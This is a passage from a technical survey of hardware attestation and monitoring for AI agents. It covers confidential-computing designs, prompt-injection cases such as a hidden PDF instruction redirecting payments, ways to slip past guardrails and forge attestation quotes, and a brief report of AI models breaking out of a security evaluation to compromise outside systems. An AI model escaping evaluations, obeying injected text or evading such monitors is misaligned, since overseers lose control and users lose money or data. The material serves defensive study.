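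Blocking an attack also did not fully restore the model's accuracy. Without an attack, gpt-oss-120b made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. With the planted instruction this fell to 71.2%, and the policy raised it only to 81%, because refusing a call signals an error to the model but leaves the malicious text in its context. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the attack cut the rate from 76% to 18.3%, and the policy raised it to 27.3%. The researchers did not test policies on agents that were not under attack, so they have no figure for how often a policy blocks legitimate work. Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to answer.

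### The assumptions behind Omega

Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes the check will behave as its measurement implies, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise. This is a strong assumption because the platform hashes an agent's code when fetching it and then reuses the stored hash. If a malicious web page later exploits a bug in that code, the attestation report will still contain the original hash.

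The assumption is weaker still for models. The researchers list attestation as the defence against a model provider who builds in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But a hash only identifies the weights, so a model released with the backdoor will pass attestation. They also rely on attestation to deal with malicious tools, so they left those attacks out of the benchmark. That works only if the tool's server can attest and somebody has examined its code.

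Omega's threat model also excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels. Excluding side channels favours Omega in the comparison with separate machines, because Omega's agents share more software and could learn more about one another from timing.

### Sharing memory between separate machines

Omega puts its agents in one virtual machine partly because separate ones communicate slowly. On current processors, each page of a confidential virtual machine's memory is either private to that machine or readable by the host. To exchange data, two machines have to encrypt it, pass it through the host's memory and decrypt it. Two machines that run the same model also each need a full copy.

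Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, removed this restriction on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart of TDX and SEV-SNP. Arm calls a confidential virtual machine a realm. The hardware keeps the host out of all realms, but a small piece of firmware keeps the realms apart from one another, so changing the firmware is enough to let two realms share memory. AMD's processors tie each private page to a single virtual machine, so the researchers say sharing would require new hardware. They believe Intel could allow it by changing its TDX module.

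CAEC sets up a shared region in five steps.

1. The firmware gives every new realm a unique identifier and includes it in the realm's attestation.
2. The owners of the two realms check each other's attestation. Each owner then tells its own realm the other's identifier.
3. One realm offers part of its memory to the other and decides whether the other may write to it or only read it.
4. The second realm names the realm it expects to share with, and reserves a region of the same size.
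5. If the two requests match, the firmware gives both realms access to the same physical memory. The realm that offered the memory can withdraw it at any time.

CAEC's identifier prevents a malicious host from replacing an approved realm with its own. Arm's standard firmware identifies realms by a memory address that the host chooses, so the host could wait until the owners had finished their checks, shut down the approved realm, and start another at the same address. CAEC gives the replacement a new identifier, so the sharing request no longer matches.

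With CAEC, exchanging messages took 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting them with OpenSSL, and the difference grew with message size. Exchanging messages this way was as fast as exchanging unencrypted messages through the host's memory. Abdollahi and colleagues also let two or three realms share one copy of a small language model, which reduced total memory use by 16.6 to 44.4%. In the best case, three realms with a three-billion-parameter model needed 4.3 gigabytes instead of 7.8. Answers from a smaller model took 13.4 seconds whether it was in shared or private memory. Any realm that uses a shared model has to trust the realm that offered it, because that realm can still overwrite the weights.

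The changes add 1,825 lines to the firmware, about 6%. They add much less to the trusted computing base than the layer of Linux and Python that all of Omega's agents share. However, no commercial hardware supported CCA at the time of the research. The researchers confirmed that CAEC works on Arm's software simulator, which cannot give realistic timings. For the speed tests, they used a Radxa single-board computer, which lacks the hardware to keep the host out of a realm, so they imitated the separation in software. The argument for CAEC's security therefore depends on an analysis of the design, which the researchers have not formally verified.

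### An agent divided among realms on one device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, uses CAEC to protect an agent on a personal device. It puts the agent's program, the model and each outside application in separate realms. The model's developer, the agent's developer and a bank could all have software on one phone without trusting one another or the phone's operating system. Each realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets. The realm's owner checks its attestation, then sends it the weights, instructions or access keys over an encrypted connection. The realms pass prompts and answers through CAEC's shared memory.

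A break-in has narrower consequences here than in Omega, because an attacker who takes over the agent's realm can misuse the agent but can't read the weights in the model's realm. The design has no policy engine, though, so it does not stop a manipulated agent from sending a harmful request through an approved channel.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner on the same kind of board, with two small models. AgenTEE took about 4 to 5% longer per query than running the agent and the model as ordinary processes, and 1 to 2.5% longer than using two ordinary virtual machines. This suggests that much of the overhead comes from using virtual machines. These figures are medians of nine queries.

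The percentages are a poor guide to overhead on a modern phone, because inference on the board was extremely slow. The chatbot took 290 seconds to answer one query with a one-billion-parameter model. Passing the messages took 0.03 seconds of that, which would still be only 1% on a device that answers in three seconds. But the overhead of a realm is unknown when a phone's AI accelerator runs the model, because the board's test did not use an accelerator. The tests also covered only the exchange between agent and model, in two realms. They did not include an outside application in a third realm, so they did not measure tool calls. Like TZ-LLM, AgenTEE excludes physical attacks, although it aims partly to protect a developer's weights on a device that somebody else owns.

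### From single tasks to months of use

Forough and two colleagues, who all also worked on AgenTEE, conclude in their survey that no established framework yet combines these protections for agents in production. Each test of Omega and AgenTEE ran for a single task or query. Omega's longest task had 31 turns, which would take about a minute at two seconds a turn. An agent that works for months would face several problems that such short tests don't cover.

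Patching Omega's platform software interrupts every company's agents at once. Omega's trusted monitor contains the reference values for that software, so a patch requires a new monitor with a new launch measurement. The operator then has to restart the shared virtual machine, which erases whatever the agents had not saved. Each user has to attest the platform again, and the platform has to hash the model again. With separate virtual machines, the operator could update one agent at a time.

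A user who attests the platform only once also doesn't learn about problems discovered later. If AMD or NVIDIA withdraws its approval of a firmware version in the second week, the user's encrypted connection keeps working. To catch this, users would have to repeat the platform attestation regularly, which takes 8.3 seconds each time, and decide what to do with a task already under way.

Omega's memory log grows with every saved state. Bodea and colleagues do not report how long an agent takes to read a log with a million entries, or whether an application recovers if the machine crashes after writing an entry but before incrementing the counter.

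Policies would need maintenance too. A company adds suppliers, changes its spending limits and connects new tools, and each change produces a new policy with a new hash. The benchmark's simulated tools never changed, and the researchers wrote all the policies themselves. The benchmark also didn't test whether an employee who has to approve dozens of payments a day might eventually stop reading them.

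## Attesting what an agent received and did

In a prompt injection, a document carries hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. For example, a supplier's PDF might include an instruction, in white text on a white page, for the invoice agent to send the money to a different account. The attack changes only the agent's context, so an agent that obeys still attests correctly.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested how much it helps to check an agent's configuration. They simulated organisations whose agents send one another requests. Before an agent ran, their software compared the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions. They tried each attack about 75 times in total across five models, and a panel of language models judged whether the attack had failed.

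| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Replace the standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The 52% came from models that refused the hidden instructions on their own. Two models never refused, and another refused in 93% of trials. The perfect scores also depend on honest reports. The check ran inside the simulation. In the software Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's own host reports the configuration, so a compromised host could send a false report.

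An agent's answer cannot be checked against a reference value either, because nobody can publish the hash of a correct answer that depends on input that has not arrived yet, such as an email. Running the model again may also give a different answer, because language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains that for an exact repeat, the attested state would have to include the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The second run would also need an identical numerical set-up, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a perfect repeat would show only that the model had produced the answer, not that the answer was correct.

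Standards bodies have only begun to address how to attest what an agent received and did. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". The draft specification, MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), adds a layer of runtime evidence to the layers for the platform and the software image. The runtime layer covers the integrity of the kernel and running applications, which a prompt injection leaves intact.

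### Hashing every input

*EXIA*, a paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, proposes External-Input Attestation, a method that measures everything that enters a protected program. It is meant to detect memory corruption, in which an attacker sends data that overwrites part of a program's memory and so takes control of it. These attacks all begin with a write that the user did not intend, so the method records every write from outside.

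They model the program as a state machine, in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. The launch measurement identifies the starting state. A running hash, the External-Input Measurement (EIM), then covers the inputs e₁, e₂ and so on:

EIMᵢ = Hash(EIMᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hash(eᵢ)).

This is the same operation as extending a TPM register, but applied to inputs instead of software. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a small recorder runs at privilege level 0, the protected program at level 2 and the guest operating system at level 3.

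1. The operating system passes an input to the recorder, which copies it into memory that the operating system cannot reach.
2. The recorder hashes the input, extends the EIM and sets a flag that marks the input as new.
3. The program checks the flag, reads the input and clears the flag. If the flag is not set, someone may be replaying an old input, so the program stops.
4. The user's software computes the same chain from what the user sent and compares it with the EIM that comes back with the answer.

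The recorder hashes each input before the program reads it, so an input that takes over the program is already in the chain. The program cannot remove it because it has no access to level 0. The recorder also measures the results of system calls, the program's requests to the operating system, because a hostile operating system could use those results to attack the program.

In tests on an AMD server, hashing took 1.51 milliseconds for each four-kilobyte page. For two small image classifiers, this added 0.5 to 18% to inference time, and the overhead was lowest with large batches. A second prototype added 0.47% to the training time of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but it ran on an emulator.

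At 1.51 milliseconds a page, hashing a 10,000-token conversation (about 40 kilobytes of text) would take 15 milliseconds. Hashing a one-megabyte PDF would take about 0.4 seconds, a fifth of a two-second step. If the program loaded 140 gigabytes of weights as an input, hashing them would take 14 hours. This rate is under three megabytes a second, far below what a modern processor can do, so better hashing code would probably remove most of the delay. Huang and colleagues also suggest hashing in parallel with the program's work.

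Free text is a bigger obstacle than speed. To compute the reference value, the user needs to know every input. Huang and colleagues limit the current version to cases where the user does, because either the training data is public or the program receives data only from its own user. An agent that searches the web reads pages its user has never seen. An event log could list those pages, but somebody would still have to judge each one.

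A match also does not rule out prompt injection. If the user forwards the supplier's PDF without noticing the white text, both sides hash the same file and get the same value. Huang and colleagues treat harm from an input that the user meant to send as a reliability problem, outside their security guarantee. This excludes the main attack on an agent, though it is reasonable for a database, where such an input might cause a crash. The method does give an agent's user evidence that the cloud operator has not added, dropped, altered or reordered the documents the user sent. Omega's per-request report covers the user's input in a similar way.

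### Signing an answer together with its guardrail

Users of an online agent may distrust its developer more than the cloud operator. The developer can advertise a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, answers or tool calls, and then switch it off to save money. Users cannot inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating a public program from a private one.

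1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and starts it in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent as a secret input, which the measurement does not cover. Every message to or from the agent passes through the wrapper.
3. The agent answers a request under the guardrail's control. The wrapper calculates Hash(input, response) and asks the TEE for an attestation that contains this hash and the wrapper's own measurement.
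4. The user computes the expected measurement from the published source code, hashes the input and response, and checks both values and the signature.

The response needs no reference value here because the user already has it and only checks that it went through the wrapper. In simulated attacks, verification failed whenever the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the attestation or the text of a response.

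They built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Average times in milliseconds were:

| Task | In the TEE | Outside | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 | 421 | 30% |
| Answer, safety test | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 | 15,964 | 28% |
| Answer, factual test | 2,408 | 1,930 | 25% |
| Creating the attestation | 98 | – | – |

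Verification took the user another five milliseconds. If the steps run one after another, an answer with a safety check takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The server cost 19.2 cents per hour instead of about one cent, or 18.5 times as much, because a Nitro enclave must hold its whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine.

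Users of this version have to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor takes the measurement and protects the keys. They also have to trust the outside services that ran both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not the weights that produced the reply.

Jin and colleagues warn against reading or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. The guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can experiment privately until the agent gets harmful answers past it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice with a valid proof attached. The private agent might also run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To prevent that, they suggest restricting the agent's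 private part to text instructions with no executable code.

The hash also lacks a nonce from the user. A developer could ask the agent the same question repeatedly and send the user whichever answer they prefer, with a genuine attestation. They could also reuse an old answer, unless the user checks a timestamp or adds something unique to the question.

### Checking actions against the job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that monitors what an agent does to files, programs and network connections on a supercomputing cluster. The agent runs with a scientist's login and can open every project that the scientist can. A file in shared storage may contain hidden instructions to copy another project's data into messages to the agent's language model provider. Ordinary access controls would not flag this, because the login is valid, the user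 is allowed to open the files, and the cluster permits the encrypted connection.

AEGIS gives each job a signed profile of limits. The profile lists the folders the agent may read or change, the network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, how long it may run and which other agents it may exchange data with. A person can write the profile from scratch or from a template, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser profile.

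Small programs inside the Linux kernel record six kinds of system call, including those that open files, start programs and connect to the network. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can raise an alert even when each action is permitted on its own. AEGIS slows the job, removes its file access, suspends it or ends it, depending on how serious the violation is.

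The researchers tried four attacks on one server, three times each: instructions in shared files, instructions in a temporary folder shared by two users' jobs, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to leak data. AEGIS detected all of them. The median delay was half a second, because the attacks came halfway through each one-second interval. Between 50 and 519 bytes had left the server before detection, which is enough for a password or an encryption key but not a genome. With ten-second intervals, the delay was five seconds.

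The error rates are based on very few cases. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions in six workflows. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that acts every two seconds would set off 18 false alarms an hour.

In a separate, scripted version of the attacks, AEGIS caught all four only with an optional list of known injection phrases turned on. With the list off, as it is by default, it caught three and missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of three other checks also let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none. Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the checks, so these results show that each check works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how AEGIS would handle attacks designed by others.

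The central verifier used 0.04% of processor time. The kernel probes slowed opening files by 24% and reading them by 28%, but those tests did nothing else, so a real job would normally slow down much less.

AEGIS describes its evidence as attestation, but ordinary software signs it. Li and colleagues assume the kernel, collector and job scheduler are sound. Somebody with full control of the server could falsify the records before the collector signs them. Running the kernel and collector in a confidential virtual machine would let an outsider check which versions started, but the researchers did not test this.

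The records are also too coarse for some jobs. For the invoice agent, AEGIS would record a connection to the bank and the number of bytes sent, but not the payee or the amount, which are already encrypted at that point. A small leak inside permitted messages to the model provider would also stay within every limit. Omega can apply finer rules because its orchestrator reads the arguments of each tool call.

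### Who vouches for an action record

When an agent makes a wrong payment, the company using it will want to know what the agent did and who approved it. Sokolov proposes an action evidence package, a signed record of the action, the person or system that authorised it, the inputs, the tool calls and the outcome. Each record contains a hash of earlier material, so later tampering can be detected. But the agent's own software writes the record, so somebody who has replaced the model or disabled a safety filter can still produce a complete and correctly signed account.

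Sokolov therefore ties the record to a TPM quote. In his initial test, the quote's signed data included a hash of the outcome together with a fresh nonce, and a register held a stand-in for the model's hash. The verifier then gave two verdicts, one on whether the record showed a valid authorisation and the other on whether the platform's evidence matched its reference values, contradicted them or was out of date. An action could be rated "authorised, contested" if the record showed a valid authorisation but a different model had run. The verifier distinguished all three platform verdicts and rejected a forged outcome, but the test used a software TPM emulator and an invented record.

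In a later test, Sokolov extended a register with the outcome's hash. He had written the outcome himself, so he knew the expected register value and gave it to the verifier in advance. With a real agent, the verifier would have to recompute the value from the record it receives, as with the event log in the first section.

In both versions, the TPM signs whatever hash it receives. If the agent's software writes "paid 200 dollars" after paying 800, the signed record preserves the false statement. The table groups the parts of such a record by source.

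| Part of the record | Source | What a valid hardware signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and launch image | Hashes from the hardware or measured boot | Whether the software has flaws |
| Model | A hash, if measured software loaded the weights; otherwise a name that software supplies | With only a name, whether that model ran |
| Policy | A hash from the platform's software | Whether the software applied the policy to every action |
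| Tool calls | A log from the platform's software | Whether the log is complete |
| Type of data used | A label that a person or program assigned | Whether the label is correct |
| Outcome | A statement from the agent's software | Whether it happened |

Software reports are more reliable when the launch measurement covers the program that writes them and the agent cannot alter that program. The log is then as trustworthy as the program's code, provided nobody has taken over the program since launch. A receipt signed by the bank would be better evidence of the outcome than anything the agent's machine could sign.

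TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an attempt to standardise these records. It records the runtime environment, software, policies, data labels and tool use in one signed file. It takes its claim format and division of roles from existing IETF standards, and uses a draft standard for entering records in a public ledger (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A customer could then compare records from different clouds without a separate verification program for each. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page, labels it a developer preview that may still change in ways that break compatibility.

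OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. AMD and Intel make the processors that sign such records, and Microsoft rents out those processors, so most of the backers would profit if customers began to demand the records. The Linux Foundation (2026) cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE. The foundation also announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. The foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, and Infosecurity Magazine corrected its article after learning of the removal.

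OPAQUE (2026) promises more than the TRACE format can deliver. Its chief executive says that TRACE can prove what AI agents "actually did". The company cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that a written policy does not prove which controls stayed in force. That argument is sound, and a hardware-backed record could help investigators establish which policy file the platform had loaded. But the list of tools in a TRACE record still comes from software. If an agent escaped through a route the software did not monitor, the record would omit the escape and still have a valid signature.

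### An old quote that still passed

All these schemes depend on the verifier rejecting old evidence. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) sent his action records through Project Veraison, a widely available open-source implementation of the RATS verifier, and found that it never reported evidence as out of date.

Veraison has a general framework and a separate module for each kind of hardware. The framework issues a new nonce for each session and repeats it in the signed result. The module that Sokolov tested, tpm-enacttrust, checked only the signature and the register values, not whether the nonce inside the quote matched the one the framework had issued. The nonce in the signed result therefore did not prove that the quote was fresh.

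An operator could exploit this by replaying an old quote. On Monday, the machine runs approved software and the operator saves a valid quote. On Wednesday, the operator installs altered software and, when the verifier sends a new nonce, returns Monday's quote. The signature is genuine and the registers match, so Veraison approves the machine and includes the new nonce in its result. Unlike a rollback of saved memory, this attack leaves the agent's data unchanged and affects only the verification.

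Sokolov found the same missing nonce comparison in the source code of Veraison's other TPM module, parsec-tpm, but did not run that module. The modules for AMD's SEV-SNP and for two Arm technologies do compare the nonces. He used an emulated TPM, but a real chip would have produced the same result because the fault was in the verifier.

His correction adds a line of code that makes the quote's nonce available to the verifier's policy, and a short policy that compares that nonce with the session's. With these changes, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the same quote in a later one.

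Sokolov reported the fault on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a project contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include Sokolov's comparison policy, so an organisation that uses either TPM module should check that its own verifier rejects an old quote when it is replayed.

### The rules still need an author

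The argument for attesting behaviour is that a limit on what an agent does can cover unforeseen outcomes, whichever model the agent uses and however an attacker phrases the injected instruction. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, with rules on database access, 75% of repeated transactions were stopped, up from 15%, as were 71% of unauthorised changes to another organisation's records, up from 16%. Agents completed 92% of normal tasks with all the defences on and 91% without them.

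The same experiment supports the objection that somebody must write the rules and check them. The rule against repeated transactions looked for a transaction number in the agent's request. Some models left the number out, so the rule did not apply. The researchers could not write a rule to block one attack, in which a single request collects private data from two offices, because legitimate requests look the same. They log such requests for a person to review.

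Li and colleagues accept that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles and that people need to review the profiles for sensitive deployments. Having a language model draft a profile saves work, but if the draft permits too much, the verifier will correctly report that the agent stayed within limits that were too loose. Jin and colleagues face the same problem with guardrails, and expect most users to rely on researchers and shared tests to identify good ones, since few will judge the code themselves.

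The objection is strongest where harm depends on meaning, since a misleading market report can meet the same limits on files, addresses and amounts as an honest one. But rules for spending, data access and permitted recipients are manageable to write. An accountant can read a ten-line payment policy and spot a missing limit, while nobody can find such a gap by reading 70 billion weights. The company that would lose the money should itself approve the policy and check that the hash in each attestation matches the version it approved.

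## Attacks on the hardware and on what it leaks

An attestation quote can be trusted only if the key that signed it stays secret, and the processor is supposed to keep that key from the machine's owner. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that access protected data on the wires between a server's processor and its memory modules. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The researchers used WireTap and TEE.fail to obtain Intel signing keys and forge quotes that passed verification.

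### Encryption that repeats itself

The attacks exploit a choice that Intel and AMD made so that their processors could encrypt very large memories quickly. The processor encrypts each block of data with a key K and the block's physical address a:

ciphertext = Encrypt(K, a, data).

The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same data produces different ciphertexts at different addresses. But writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker observing the memory bus can therefore recognise a repeated value and, with enough known values for comparison, work out a secret. An old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly at its original address, so an attacker who can alter memory can replay it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this repetition of ciphertext as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

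SGX on personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. The processor had to store this value for each block of memory and protect the stored values too, since an attacker could otherwise restore an old block together with its old value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the server design a step back that Intel took to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

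A rough calculation shows why this is hard to reverse for inference. Suppose a processor stored an eight-byte number and an eight-byte integrity tag for every 64-byte block. The 140-gigabyte model from the first section has about 2.2 billion blocks, so the numbers and tags would add 35 gigabytes. A CPU running the model reads all the weights in every decode step, so it would have to fetch 175 gigabytes per step instead of 140. If memory speed is the limit, throughput would fall by a fifth, compared with the 5.5 to 11% that Chrapek and colleagues found for TDX on one processor. Weights seldom change, so a design could use a single number for a large area of them, but this would help less with the KV cache, which grows with every token.

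On a server with a confidential GPU, the weights are inside the GPU's package most of the time, where an interposer on a memory slot cannot reach them. The CPU's memory still holds the prompts, the keys for the encrypted channel to the GPU and the software that signs quotes. Intel could in principle give stronger encryption to the signing software alone, but this would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a secret key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain system, without attacking the signing software.

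### What the three attacks obtained

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM's interposer for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It can both read and alter memory traffic. The team told The Hacker News (2025) that the device behaves normally during the server's start-up checks, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. An earlier attack, BadRAM, used 10 dollars' worth of equipment to make a memory module appear larger than it was (SecurityWeek). Start-up checks detect BadRAM but miss the interposer, because it starts redirecting addresses only after they have run.

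WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use interposers that only observe. Earlier research had estimated the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under 1,000 dollars from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also had to modify the server's operating system kernel, which an operator can readily do.

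| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Products attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under 50 euros | Under 1,000 dollars | Under 1,000 dollars |
| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to protected SGX memory; sensitive data on AMD | An Intel signing key and forged SGX quotes | An Intel signing key, forged SGX and TDX quotes; a customer's signing key on AMD |
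| Vendors' response | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model |

The time required is less certain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. A news report reproduced in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail. Either time for TEE.fail is short enough to fit within a technician's ordinary maintenance visit.

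Chuang and colleagues extracted from Intel's hardware the key of the enclave that certifies quoting enclaves, which let them certify their own signing keys. The machine had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so a verifier cannot avoid the problem by requiring current firmware. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a key that a customer's software was using inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's secrecy, but AMD's hardware signs attestation reports with a different key.

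### A forged quote beside a genuine GPU report

Including a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU quote normally stops an operator from pairing reports from two different servers (see the second section). An operator with a stolen Intel key can get around this protection by forging the whole quote, including the hash.

In the hospital's case, the forged quote would list the approved firmware and server code, the hospital's nonce, and a public key whose private half the operator holds. The operator would request a report from a genuine H100 elsewhere and put its hash in the quote. All the signatures would verify and the measurements would match, so the hospital would encrypt its patient notes with the operator's key and send them to an ordinary server.

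Chuang and colleagues showed that this works in practice. They used forged TDX quotes and a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer to make a notebook program and a language model front end pass attestation while both ran without any TEE protection. They do not report obtaining an NVIDIA signing key. The NVIDIA attestation described a real GPU that was not doing the work.

A combined report is therefore only as trustworthy as its CPU half. The same limit applies to verification services such as the one Intel runs with NVIDIA, which Intel (2026) now describes as covering the B200 as well as the H100. Such a service can check signatures and reference values more reliably than a customer could, but it would presumably accept a quote signed with a stolen key until Intel revoked that key, which Intel can do only after somebody learns of the leak.

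One leaked key also endangers customers of honest clouds. An attacker can extract it from a server at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere, as long as the customer accepts any genuine Intel processor. Sakurai proposes that the organisation that owns a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The verifier then compares this identifier with the one in Intel's or AMD's evidence. A stolen key remains tied to the identifier of the processor it came from, and the cloud would not have certified the attacker's home server. The extra check took about five milliseconds.

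Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD lets a cloud provider install signing keys specific to that provider. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google's cloud did not yet sign any statement that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its custody, whereas Microsoft's did. These schemes protect a customer who trusts the cloud provider from an outsider posing as that provider, but they do not help if the hospital distrusts the provider itself.

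### A root secret taken by software

The memory-bus attacks require physical access to the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract a more fundamental secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which AMD's threat model allows.

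The secret is the seed from which each Milan chip derives its report-signing keys. AMD designed the derivation so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly and gives newer firmware a value from earlier in the chain. In simplified form, with a maximum version number of 255, firmware version v receives

key material(v) = Hash applied 255 − v times to the seed.

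Hashing version 20's value ten more times gives version 10's, but recovering version 20's value from version 10's would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks into version 10 therefore learns nothing about the keys of later versions, although someone with the seed can calculate all of them.

Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They found that AMD had protected the memory holding the seed against reading but not properly against changes, which let them recover the seed. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including patched ones.

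AMD acknowledged the first step and published a security brief about it in May 2026. In reply to the second, AMD wrote that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on the first step, which uses an already disclosed flaw. AMD overlooks that the derivation is meant to keep new keys safe after old firmware has failed. The result applies to Milan, and Shen and Qin do not claim it for later generations. A verifier that needs strong evidence should refuse reports from Milan processors, whatever firmware version they list.

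### The operator who holds the machine

Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that such attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021. It therefore did not assign them numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For newer processors, it recommends an optional integrity mode, which helps against Battering RAM by detecting certain alterations. The mode does not hide repeated ciphertext, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists these newer processors as affected by the TEE.fail attack. AMD also plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

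The threat model doesn't fully explain which attacks vendors fix. AMD assigned a CVE number to BadRAM. In December 2025 it also issued firmware updates for another attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack needs physical access and AMD considers it out of scope too. Whether an update can fix the fault seems to matter as much as whether the attacker needs physical access. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption of processors already sold.

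Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues call it a clear gap that server TEEs still rely on the operator for physical security. The threat models also fit together awkwardly within a single server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* assumes an attacker who may have physical access and may tamper with the PCIe link to the GPU, but Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude an interposer on a memory slot of the same server.

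Both sides describe the technology correctly, and their dispute is about what sellers may promise. A TEE still stops a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or an administrator who has a password but no access to the building, but it does not stop a company that decides to open its own servers. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025 and is quoted in the Ritual employee's post, takes a more modest view. She considers it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether, and sees the purpose as making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

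Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, and an interposer attack there would involve several people who might disclose it. The post's author worries more about secret legal orders, and counts over 11,000 US national security letters in 2023. Those letters are used to demand records. It is speculative, as the author partly concedes, to infer that secret orders would lead a provider or chipmaker to surrender a TEE's secrets.

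The demonstrations prove that a hobbyist's budget is enough to break the guarantee, but they don't show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers used machines they controlled and test versions of the blockchain services. Incident reports would not settle the question either, because a verifier cannot tell a forged quote from a genuine one.

HSM makers, by contrast, assume that the attacker has the device. Under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, a Level 3 device must erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, an envelope around the circuits must detect penetration from any direction, and the device must guard against abnormal voltage and temperature. An HSM keeps all its working memory inside the envelope, whereas a server's memory sits in slots so that technicians can replace it, and its contents cross exposed wires.

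The invoice agent's owner can still benefit from this difference by keeping the payment key in an HSM. An operator who breaks into the server's memory can then request payments within the limit but can't take the key and sign without limit. A separate chip without an HSM's envelope gives weaker protection. *Hello Again* (2026) used an interposer on a laptop's mainboard to attack the flash-chip counters meant to prevent rollback.

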